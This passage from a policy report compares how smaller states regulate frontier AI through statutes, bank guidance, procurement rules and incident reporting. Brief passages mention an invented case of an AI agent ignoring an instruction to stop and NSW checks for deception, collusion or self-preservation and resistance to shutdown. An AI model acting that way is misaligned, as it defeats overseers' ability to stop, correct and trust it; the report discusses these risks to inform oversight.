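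The statute supports the abstract. Article 30 lets the science ministry support voluntary testing and certification. It also requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as health care and lending, to make an effort to obtain certification beforehand. That duty would be hard to breach, and it depends on how people use the AI rather than on what the underlying model can do.

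Article 32 is closer to the European rules. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large AI systems throughout their life, to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to report the results to the ministry. This is a binding duty to assess risk, and Schwab and colleagues count it as one elsewhere in their paper. But the article does not prescribe adversarial testing or any other kind of evaluation.

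The decree that implements the act limits Article 32 to systems that meet all three of its conditions. The system must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the ministry reportedly held that no model in Korea or abroad met all three. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10²⁶ operations almost a year earlier. Either the ministry did not accept such estimates or the other two conditions ruled the model out. The compute threshold will exclude fewer models each year, so whether Article 32 covers any model will increasingly depend on how the ministry interprets the other two conditions.

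The penalties are small. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines should not begin before January 2027. The maximum fine will then be 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company that breaches Article 32 risks it only if it also ignores an order to comply. In the invented example, a company would spend 2 to comply with a rule it could ignore at almost no cost.

Korea's threshold may still be useful because it matches California's. An American developer whose model falls under Article 32 will usually have made a similar assessment for California already, so Korea can ask to see it with little extra work for the developer. If other small markets chose the same threshold and duties, they would begin to resemble the seven identical markets in the example. Korea's rules would affect the model itself only if they required more than documents.

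### What developers have changed

The clearest documented changes come from data protection, and several of them applied only in Europe. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. To return, it improved its privacy notices, gave people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age, none of which required retraining the model. In the same week it gave ChatGPT users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training. Italy may well have hastened that worldwide change, although OpenAI faced other critics too.

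Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after it had answered the Irish regulator's questions and added privacy controls. Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would not release in the EU its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. That September, it used the Llama 3.2 licence to withhold them from companies based there. Meta mainly blamed data protection law. The EU is a huge market, but Meta had little direct income to lose because it was giving these models away. It released them elsewhere without changing them to suit EU rules.

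These cases complicate the contrast between data protection and AI. Christoph uses the GDPR as an example of a law that firms could not comply with one market at a time. Yet when regulators applied it to chatbots, companies did so by changing notices, settings, licences and launch dates, which are cheap to vary by country.

### What California would have brought about anyway

The most visible change in AI safety is that leading developers now publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. The first frameworks came before the laws that now require them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, a group of leading companies promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to do the same. The EU's Code followed in July 2025. California's SB 53,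 signed that September, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks from January 2026.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Code with six American state bills, the Seoul commitments and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. They all share nearly the same core, in which a developer writes a safety framework, publishes it at least in part, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and takes measures to reduce the risk. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did. The largest American developers would therefore probably do most of this even without the EU.

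CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any US state law it examined. The Commission can also demand access to a model and take it off the market. But Illinois has approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory, which the AI Act does not do. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 and then removed it.

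A separate European effect would be easiest to detect among developers whose largest models took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU presumes that their models pose a systemic risk, while California's SB 53 does not cover them. Alibaba is a possible case, since Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-Max falls in that range, but Alibaba has not signed the Code. If it began adversarial testing to meet European requirements and released the tested model worldwide, SB 53 could not explain the change. Nobody has documented such a case yet.

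The comparison with SB 53 also assumes SB 53 will remain in force. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome. Leicht expects the administration to resist European enforcement too, but it cannot repeal a European law. If SB 53 were struck down or overridden, the EU would still require risk assessments from the largest developers, and the AI Act would matter more to Americans than it does now.

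## Rules on how AI is bought and used

Few governments can threaten a developer with the loss of a market as large as Europe's. But a government can use existing oversight of institutions to control how people use a foreign model, often without a new law or any dealings with the developer. For example, a bank needs a licence from its supervisor, a court follows the rules of a judicial council, and a ministry spends public money under purchasing rules.

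Schwab and colleagues call a rule sectoral if it governs one field, such as health or elections, and deals with AI as part of that field. Of the 101 legal and policy texts they mapped, 25 are sectoral, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Finance has the most provisions (21), followed by digital services (17), criminal law (12), elections (11) and the courts (10). The sectoral provisions all come from ten of the twenty jurisdictions.

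None of the five financial texts is a statute, but four of them, from the UAE, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel, contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable soft law. They classed a recommendation as enforceable whenever the body behind it had enforcement powers, so the figure should be read with some caution. None of the 15 are in the fifth text because it is only an advisory committee's report to India's central bank.

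### From a guidance note to a bank's contracts

On 11 February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) published the AI guidance note that applies to the Abu Dhabi bank and its chatbot. The note covers every financial institution the central bank licenses, as CBUAE (2026) announced twelve days later. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* says the principles are non-binding but the expectations are clear.

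According to the law firm Hadef & Partners (2026), the central bank expects the bank to start with an inventory of its AI systems, including models from outside suppliers. The bank then identifies "high-impact decisions", which materially affect a customer's access to financial products. A chatbot that gives out branch opening hours makes no such decisions, but it would if the bank connected it to its lending system and let it turn down applications. The central bank would then expect customers to know that they are dealing with AI, get a meaningful explanation of the decision and be able to ask for a human review. It would also expect the bank to test the system for bias at least once a year and after any material change to the model.

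The central bank also holds a bank responsible for AI that the bank buys from a supplier. The bank therefore needs a contract that lets it audit the supplier, obtain information about the model and suspend the system if necessary. It should also have qualified outsiders review the supplier's cybersecurity every year. Hadef & Partners think many institutions may have to renegotiate their AI and cloud contracts.

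A large American developer may well refuse any audit by a mid-sized bank in Abu Dhabi. The bank could then look for a cloud company that will give the assurances, run an open-weight model itself, or avoid using the chatbot for lending. None of these options would require the developer to change its model.

Hadef & Partners expect the central bank, when it inspects a bank, to assess AI within its existing frameworks for credit, conduct and operational risk. If an examiner finds that nobody at the bank can explain why it refused loans, the examiner may not need to cite the guidance note, because the central bank already has rules on consumer protection, outsourcing and model management.

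Article 168 of the UAE's central bank law sets the penalties for breaching the bank's "regulations, decisions, rules, standards, guidelines or instructions" (UAE Legislation, *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Central Bank*, 2025). They range from a caution to a fine of a billion dirhams (about $272 million) and loss of the licence. The governor can impose most of them alone, but only the board can revoke a licence.

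The law does not settle whether a note that lawyers call non-binding is one of those "guidelines". A bank could argue that it is not, but it would have to do so after being sanctioned, and it would remain under the same supervisor whatever the outcome. It would have twenty working days after the sanction to complain to an independent committee, and could then appeal only to the Higher Federal Court. In the meantime, the central bank can enforce the sanction unless the committee suspends it, and can take a fine directly from the bank's accounts.

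Suppose following the note costs a bank 3 million dirhams a year and its licence is worth 2 billion. If the bank puts the yearly chance of losing the licence over AI at 0.2 percent, its expected loss is 4 million a year, so complying is cheaper. Nobody outside the central bank knows the real probability, but the central bank does punish firms. In December CBUAE (2025) revoked the licence of a currency exchange house, Omda Exchange, and fined it 10 million dirhams after examinations found violations. In July CBUAE (2026) fined a foreign bank's branch 1.82 million dirhams for failing to issue a liability letter, which sets out what a customer owes, within seven days. Neither case involved AI, but a bank that has seen a competitor fined that much over a letter will probably read the AI note closely.

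The UAE's AI ministry also published ethics principles in 2022 that rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. These principles are more strongly worded but probably have less effect, because they are advisory and no bank's licence depends on them.

### Governments as customers

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys even if it has no power to license the seller. Japan revised its rules for such purchases in June 2026, in the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). The revised rules took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI* (2026).

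Each Japanese ministry has a chief AI officer, and a central advisory board has reviewed quarterly reports since June 2025, according to the policy database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Officials use a tool called the High-Risk AI Project Finder to assess a planned system based on who will use it and for what work, whether it handles confidential or personal data, and how much judgment staff apply to its output. The revision of Japan's guidelines on generative AI added procedures for high-risk projects, according to CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* (2026).

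Suppliers have to meet the testing requirements on the government's procurement check sheets. Schwab and colleagues report that the guideline requires a check before a system's release and another after each major update to the model. The second check addresses a weakness of one-off approval. If a tax office tests a chatbot in April and the supplier moves it to a new model in October, the April results may be a poor guide to how the October version answers a question on inheritance tax. Smaller updates can also change a model's behaviour, but the requirement covers only major ones.

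The check sheets also make being able to swap the model for another a baseline requirement, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, a column published by a Japanese AI vendor. If an update fails the second check, the ministry can ask for a different model without buying the whole system again. A requirement like this makes switching less expensive for a price-taker that can't bargain over how a developer trains its models.

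The guideline is formally soft law and applies only to government suppliers. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance take it to mean "obey", because they want the next contract. Leicht distinguishes between purchasing conditions that specify what evidence suppliers must produce and those that favour domestic suppliers, which he considers a step towards harmful protectionism. Japan's conditions are of the first kind, and Schwab and colleagues found none of the second in their sample. Treating domestic and foreign suppliers alike may help protect such conditions from American pressure, since a developer will find it harder to complain to Washington about a test that its Japanese competitors must also pass.

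The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess every use of AI, including AI they buy, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. The previous assessment could take more than 40 hours. Digital NSW says that the first part of the new one has 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes, and that a built-in scoring system now rates the risk instead of officials. In an example from the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services would count as high risk. The agency would need a privacy assessment and a legal review, among other safeguards, and would have to submit the chatbot to an independent committee.

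The framework also covers matters that usually concern safety researchers. Agencies have to consider whether people can shut a system down without resistance, and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. Across all twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on testing whether people can stop or override an AI system, and three of them are in this framework.

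An official in a transport department can answer part of this question by checking whether her agency can cut off an AI agent's access to its files and continue the work without the agent. She has no good way to find out whether the underlying model deceives people, and will probably rely on what the developer has published. The question is still useful if it leads agencies to ask developers for evidence, or keeps them from buying a model that comes with none.

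New South Wales may also miss some model updates. According to Apolitical, agencies must repeat the assessment when a system's features, datasets, purpose or decision context change. The list does not include new model versions, so a developer's update leads to a new assessment only if the agency notices it and treats it as a change of features. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the state issued a further policy requiring each agency to appoint an official accountable for its use of AI. That official would be responsible for noticing updates.

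### Courts, shops and online platforms

Brazil's National Council of Justice, the constitutional body that governs the country's courts, adopted a resolution on AI in March 2025. Courts must have the impact assessments of their AI systems audited. They must also report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrections. Schwab and colleagues found no other reporting duty outside EU law that has both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

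Suppose a court's drafting tool invents a precedent and a judge relies on it. If the council regards this as an adverse event, the court should report it within three days, and the council can then correct how that court uses the tool. It could also warn other courts that use the same model. But the report goes from one part of the judiciary to another, and the developer has no duty to read it or fix anything.

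In Chile, the recommendation that led shopping chatbots to identify themselves was probably a circular from the national consumer agency, Sernac. The agency issued it on 18 January 2022 (Ormeño Sarralde, 2022, *Sernac issues an interpretative circular letter on the use of artificial intelligence*), ten months before the release of ChatGPT. The circular explains how existing consumer rights, such as the right to truthful information, apply when companies use AI (OECD, 2026, *Interpretative Circular on consumer protection against the use of artificial intelligence systems*). A shop that passes off its chatbot as a person therefore risks a complaint under existing consumer law for misleading customers.

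The circular may not be the only reason for the change. California has had a law against undisclosed sales bots since 2019, and a company that sells chatbot software in many countries has good reason to include the notice by default. The Chilean expert who described the change to Schwab and colleagues also accepted that leaving such decisions to agencies is less democratic, although agencies can keep up with the technology better than a legislature.

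Platform regulators can act after a model has produced something harmful, even without knowing which model produced it. Singapore's 2025 law on harmful images, for example, puts the duty to remove an image on the service that carries it. Singapore also bans realistic fake footage of candidates during elections, and the returning officer, who runs the election, watches for breaches. In India, a platform that fails to act on unlawful AI-generated material can lose its protection against liability for what its users post.

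Pressure of this kind has changed at least one product. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Within days the social network X, which xAI owned, said that Grok's account there would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Britain, the EU, India and California were also pressing the company, so the changes can't be attributed to the two blocks alone. Both changes restricted what users could ask for, and the second applied only in some countries.

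Singapore's framework for AI agents, also from January 2026, has no such pressure behind it. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The government advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and test agents before using them. A logistics company can ignore this advice, but a bank may soon find that harder, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses banks, consulted in November 2025 on its own guidelines for managing AI risk. If its examiners begin to ask which actions a bank's agents need approval for, the advice will have much the same force as the UAE's note.

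### When a failure triggers no duty to report

When older regulations are applied to AI, the same events usually trigger them as before. A bank might have to report leaks of personal data to one authority, long outages to another and suspicious transactions to a third. The table shows how these three duties apply to five invented failures, ignoring the size thresholds in real rules.

| What happens at the bank | Data leak | Outage | Suspicious transaction |
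|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals another customer's details | Yes | No | No |
| The developer's servers fail and customers can't use the bank's app for a day | No | Yes | No |
| A criminal uses a cloned voice to move a customer's money | No | No | Yes |
| After a model update, the chatbot wrongly tells 2,000 customers that they cannot defer loan payments | No | No | No |
| An agent ignores an instruction to stop, and an employee cuts it off before it moves any money | No | No | No |

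These duties would not require anyone to report the last two failures to an authority. The wrong advice could cause some customers to lose their homes, and safety researchers most want to hear about events like the disobedient agent. The UAE's central bank expects a bank's board to receive regular reports on AI incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found no UAE provision that requires anyone to report a serious incident involving general-purpose AI to an authority. The central bank might learn about the loan advice only from complaints or at its next examination.

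Some governments have adapted their reporting triggers to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when a suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so it can identify the AI cases later. India's computer emergency team lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that firms must report within six hours. These changes help with crimes that use AI, such as those involving a cloned voice, but not with chatbot errors, because the triggers still depend on a suspected crime or a cyberattack.

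South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector go further in one respect. They tell firms to report immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or *may* happen, which could cover a near miss. But the guidelines are voluntary, and the systemic-risk threshold would probably exclude bad advice from one bank's chatbot. Brazil's resolution has the broadest reporting trigger of these because it covers adverse events involving generative AI even without a crime or a leak, but it applies only to courts.

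Some of the older financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any AI text. If a supervisor made AI errors that affect many customers a trigger under these rules, it could discover that the same model had failed at five banks in one month. It would still receive no reports from people who asked ChatGPT directly instead of going through a bank.

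### Whether suppliers changed anything

There is little evidence that purchasing conditions have changed what developers build. The new contract terms in the UAE are only a prediction by lawyers. Japan's revised guideline has been in force only since September, and there is no published example of a developer changing a model to pass its checks.

The closest thing to a product change concerns where data is stored. In May 2025 OpenAI began letting business customers in Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea store their data in their own country, and presented this as a way to meet local requirements. The option gave these customers something they wanted but did not change the model.

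The sectoral rules are partly responsible, since few of them are about the model. Of the 97 sectoral provisions, 25 give providers a duty or recommendation. Only four of those, three from Singapore and one from Britain, involve evaluating the model, and none of the four is enforceable. The enforceable provisions all apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation, so a developer can usually leave compliance to its customers.

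Evidence of copying is just as thin. Japan presented its guideline to the G7's digital ministers in Paris in May 2026 and hopes other countries will use it as a model, according to SamSearch's *Japan Sets New Standards for Secure AI Procurement at G7 Meeting* (2026). There is better evidence of a price-taker state copying rules from elsewhere. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government had modelled its AI bill closely on the EU's AI Act.

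Hodes, the practitioner who expects norms to converge through practice, argues that several sizeable economies could influence developers if they agreed on what to require of the systems they let in. Purchasing rules are a sensible place to try this, because a government can change them without a new statute. But most of the testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a kind of test without specifying a benchmark or a pass mark. Government buyers in Tokyo and Sydney could therefore both require safety testing but accept quite different results, and a developer that wanted to satisfy both would have no common target.

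## What other regulators can learn from these countries' laws

Japan's checks on the AI it buys could help an official in Lagos who has to write purchasing rules and wants to know what such checks cost, how suppliers react and which checks find real faults. This is true even if the checks never change how an American developer trains a model. A price-taker state that tries a rule first can give other governments wording to borrow, a method to reuse or a reason to choose a different approach.

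Copying another country's rule can look like learning from it. Suppose Peru adopts the 72-hour deadline that Brazilian courts have for reporting failures of generative AI. If Peruvian officials chose 72 hours because they found it in Brazil's text, they only copied it. They would have learned from Brazil if they had read a year of Brazilian reports, noticed that most arrived on time but had too little detail to be useful, and so asked for a short notice after three days and a full account after thirty. It is good evidence of learning when a government cites another country's results and changes its own rule because of them. Similar wording is much weaker evidence, because drafters often start from the same well-known law.

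Copying another country's rules can help, since a developer will find seven identical rules harder to ignore than seven different ones, but it spreads mistakes as easily as good ideas.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The survey by Schwab and colleagues is the best record of what other regulators could learn from. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They accepted only official texts as sources, not news reports or law firms' summaries. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

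The team also recorded absences. If a researcher finished searching Peruvian law and found nothing on incident reporting, the dataset has an entry for that. Most trackers would leave a blank, which could also mean that nobody had looked. The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 absences. AI models helped produce 471 of these 587 records, mainly by finding passages and suggesting classifications, and a researcher checked every suggestion against the official text.

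Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 and Brazil has 18, which together make up more than half of the binding provisions. The United Kingdom has 12 and South Korea has eight. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions, including France and Germany, have no binding provisions of their own.

Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, if EU law counts for France and Germany. Only Australia, Brazil, the EU, Japan and the UK have more than one in each. Japan does so without any binding law, so a jurisdiction's provisions can cover all four areas and still have very little legal force.

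A government looking for a definition to borrow will find the careful ones mostly in texts without legal force. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or of some part of it, such as generative AI. Nearly half of the guidance and strategy documents contain one, but only five of the twenty binding instruments do. A vague definition does no harm in a strategy, but in a statute it can decide whether a company pays a fine. The company's lawyers will look for its weak points, and most of the available definitions have never faced that scrutiny.

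The laws' definitions of covered models are also hard to align. Of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, fifteen cover a model only if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a compute threshold and a power to designate particular models. Written descriptions are harder to align than numerical thresholds because two governments may read the same description differently for years without noticing.

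The survey's methods limit what regulators can learn from it. Schwab and colleagues studied rules, not practice, so they cannot tell how many reports Brazilian courts have sent. They chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the 22 percent figure is not a global estimate. They also based their framework partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers it so completely. Longer documents tend to score higher because each section usually makes one record, so a long guideline can outscore a short, strict law. Findings that a provision is absent are less certain than findings that one exists, since a better-resourced search might still find it.

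### The four parts of a reporting duty

Incident reports are the most obvious contribution price-taker states could make, because many failures happen where people use the models. Public records of incidents are incomplete. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press coverage, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and some of the rise may come from closer attention by journalists.

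A law that requires incident reporting needs to say whom to tell, which events count, how soon to report them and what happens to those who don't. Without the first two, a hospital whose AI system has harmed a patient won't know where to report the harm or whether it has to. A duty with no deadline is hard to breach, because the hospital can always say it was about to report. If nothing happens to hospitals that stay silent, many will. The EU's data protection law covers all four points for leaks of personal data. It names an authority, defines a breach, sets a 72-hour deadline and provides for fines.

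Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. One is the Brazilian rule for courts, and the other two are in the EU's AI Act. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the harm, and enforces the deadline with fines. The 2026 amendment to the Act added a provision applying the same deadlines and fines to certain providers who report directly to the European AI Office instead of to a national authority.

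Because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, the most complete reporting duty in the sample may apply to few systems until December 2027. Article 55's reporting duty for developers of the largest models is already in force and carries fines, but it requires reports "without undue delay" and doesn't set a number of days. The Code of Practice sets a schedule for its signatories.

Elsewhere, reporting duties are less complete. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not set the level. Kenya's national strategy promises a reporting channel that does not exist yet. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE have no provision on reporting serious AI incidents. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report.

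India's omission of penalties is deliberate. The government's guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without risking a penalty, and a committee of the Reserve Bank of India recommended a tolerant approach to financial firms that disclose problems in good faith. Aviation offers some support for this approach. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. If India builds its database, regulators could compare the number and quality of its reports with those the EU gets by threatening fines.

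### One bad update in three cities

Suppose a developer updates a frontier model on a Friday evening. Banks in Frankfurt, Seoul and Mumbai use the model to look for fraud, and by Saturday it has frozen the accounts of 40,000 innocent customers in each city. Nobody has attacked the banks and no data has leaked. In each city, one customer cannot pay for insulin and ends up in intensive care. The banks may have to report the incident under older rules on computer failures, but the table covers only the AI rules that Schwab and colleagues describe.

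| | Frankfurt | Seoul | Mumbai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should report | The developer | The bank | Nobody |
| Addressee | The European AI Office | The financial supervisor | None |
| Trigger | Serious harm linked to the model | A risk that the incident becomes systemic | Not met, because there was no attack |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay", or the Code's schedule for signatories | "Immediately" | None |
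| Consequence of silence | A fine | None | None |

In the Frankfurt case, the duty to report falls on the developer. This works well if the developer learns of the harm, because it can repair the model, but it may see only that a bank's software is sending more fraud alerts than usual. The bank knows about the frozen accounts and perhaps about the customer in hospital, but the AI Act doesn't require it to report them, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its list of high-risk uses. The AI Office will probably hear about the case only if the bank complains to the developer or newspapers report the story.

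The Korean bank is better placed to notice the problem, and frozen accounts at several banks could well count as a systemic risk. But its guidelines are voluntary and do not apply to the developer. In the summer, the ministry was consulting on a notice under Korea's AI act that would cover operators of the largest systems. Schwab and colleagues think the notice may close part of this gap.

India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU, but none of them covers the 40,000 freezes. If a criminal had caused them with an AI-assisted attack, Mumbai would have had the shortest deadline of the three cities, under the computer emergency team's six-hour rule. The rules for online platforms do not cover a bank's fraud checks, and the Reserve Bank committee's proposal is not in force.

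Even if the reports from Frankfurt and Seoul both arrive, nobody is responsible for comparing them. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions has a body whose job is to combine reports about several models or deployments. California, which does have frontier developers, has a similar gap. Gomez and colleagues, whose comparison Schwab and colleagues cite, found that the state's SB 53 has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

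Iradukunda, who wrote the ILINA essay on the EU's Code, has suggested a partial remedy. A country could keep its own database of serious incidents, sort them by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office. An Indian regulator could then send the AI Office a record of what happened in Mumbai, and the office could ask the developer about both cities. This seems the most practical way for a country with no power over a developer to use what it knows. But it works only if somebody in Mumbai has collected the record, which no current rule ensures. Iradukunda also expects the better-resourced partner in such arrangements to set the agenda and the methods.

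### What has spread from Brussels and Singapore

The AI Act has separate categories for high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions have adopted the high-risk category, but none in the sample has adopted the general-purpose model category by name. South Korea comes closest, with duties for very large systems, which it defines using its own name and threshold.

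One likely reason countries copied the EU's high-risk category but not its rules for general-purpose models is that the category suits the regulators they already have. A banking supervisor in Santiago knows how to oversee lenders but may have no staff who can test a language model. Timing may also have played a part. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, contained the high-risk category but no rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added later. Governments that started drafting early had only the high-risk category to copy.

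In the best-known case of a European AI rule spreading abroad, countries copied the EU's high-risk rules without evidence that they work, because the EU has yet to apply them. So far, the EU's experience is useful as a warning about copying its law early. The EU found that it needed more time for the high-risk rules. It also dropped the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, on the ground that such codes "have limited legal effect". A legislature that copied the 2024 text today would include a power that the EU has since removed.

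Singapore took a different approach, launching a voluntary framework for AI governance at the World Economic Forum in 2019 and later adding AI Verify, a testing kit for AI systems. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) see Singapore's influence in the AI governance and ethics guide that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, issued in early 2024. They leave open whether the approach would suit economies and societies of a different size, and they say it is too early to know whether any such strategy will succeed. ASEAN seems to have adopted Singapore's ideas before anyone could show that they worked.

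Singapore's voluntary guidance may not work as well in countries that copy it. Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore's government can pass a law quickly when it thinks one is necessary, whereas legislation elsewhere may be slower and more contested. A company in Singapore that ignores voluntary guidance therefore risks getting a binding rule instead. Companies face no such threat in a country where an AI bill has spent three years in committee.

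A regulator can also add what was missing from its own earlier rule. In 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, prohibited some commercial uses of AI on personal data unless companies met certain conditions, but it had no system for certifying that they did. Its 2026 certification framework provides one under powers its data protection commissioner already had. Schwab and colleagues think several other jurisdictions could put unused rules into effect with a single addition of this kind. The approach would be easy to copy, although nobody has yet reported how well the certification works.

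Regulators who might copy one another's rules often know each other already. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the survey existed before they had a role in AI, and many are ministries or supervisors of a single sector. Banking supervisors, for example, have met for decades to compare rules on capital and fraud. An official at Kenya's central bank who wants to know how banks reacted to the UAE's guidance note can ask the people who wrote it, without waiting for either country to pass an AI law.

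### Bills that stalled

Korea's framework act shows that a price-taker state can pass a general AI law, but several others have tried and not yet succeeded. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act early, in June 2022, but the bill lapsed with all other unfinished government bills when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect another general law, because the government gives priority to commercialising AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Other governments that hope to fall back on a voluntary code may also find that the companies they most want to influence do not join.

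Chile's government modelled its AI bill closely on the AI Act, a well-known law, which saved the drafters work but did not win them allies at home. The bill has been before the legislature since 2024. At public hearings, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either, and as of July two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

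Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president ruled out an immediate vote, because he wanted agreement with the Senate first and the deputy responsible was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described the bill's plan to make AI developers pay copyright owners.

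Brazil still has more binding provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU. They come from three narrower texts, on criminal law, the courts and elections. Startupi noted that companies waiting for the general law already had to meet strict and immediate demands from the electoral court. A government whose legislature has a crowded agenda could reasonably start with narrow rules too, although they will not cover areas that no existing body supervises.

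Kenya's bill looks close to failure. It would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and a system for accrediting auditors. In October a Senate committee rejected it over fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules would hold back local innovation (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). On 4 December Whitehead reported that the committee had advised waiting for a national policy before legislating (*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). The government had opened a public consultation on a draft of that policy in July (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Korea's small fines may have made its act easier to pass, but a regulator who concludes from the two countries that fines should be low may end up with a law that large companies can ignore.

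Nigeria's bill was still in committee at the end of July. Under it, a regulator would accredit AI auditors, and the minister would have to publish a yearly report on compliance and on the law's effects in each sector. Such a report would give other governments evidence about results, which they now lack.

These delays are relevant to Leicht's prediction that foreign rules on developers will give way under American pressure. The reported obstacles in Brazil, Chile and Kenya are domestic: an election, a change of government, opposition at hearings and worry about local companies. Developers or the US government may also have lobbied quietly. But a bill that never passes cannot show whether a price-taker state would keep its rules under pressure from either, and the chance of finding out in Kenya is now remote.

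South Africa's national AI policy ran into trouble earlier, while it was still a draft. The government published it for public comment on 10 April 2026, after cabinet approval. Later that month the news outlet News24 found that several academic journals in its references did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which describes the references as AI hallucinations. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had damaged its credibility and was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

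Other regulators can learn to open every source before publishing, whoever or whatever suggested it. Schwab and colleagues used AI models for most of their records too, but a researcher compared each record with the original text. Skipping that check may delay South Africa's policy by about a year. Van Rooyen reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026) that the new draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. On 24 November, Whitehead reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026) that the officials rewriting the policy had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to discuss it. Members of parliament are now considering a dedicated AI act.

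## Testing models built in other countries

A government can test AI models without building any itself. Testing may reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard earlier than incident reports, which reach a regulator after something has gone wrong. How much the government can find out depends largely on who gives it access.

### Ways to reach a model

A government can test a model before release if the developer agrees. The developer may supply a version with the safeguards switched off, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. It may also let testers read the reasoning the model writes while it works.

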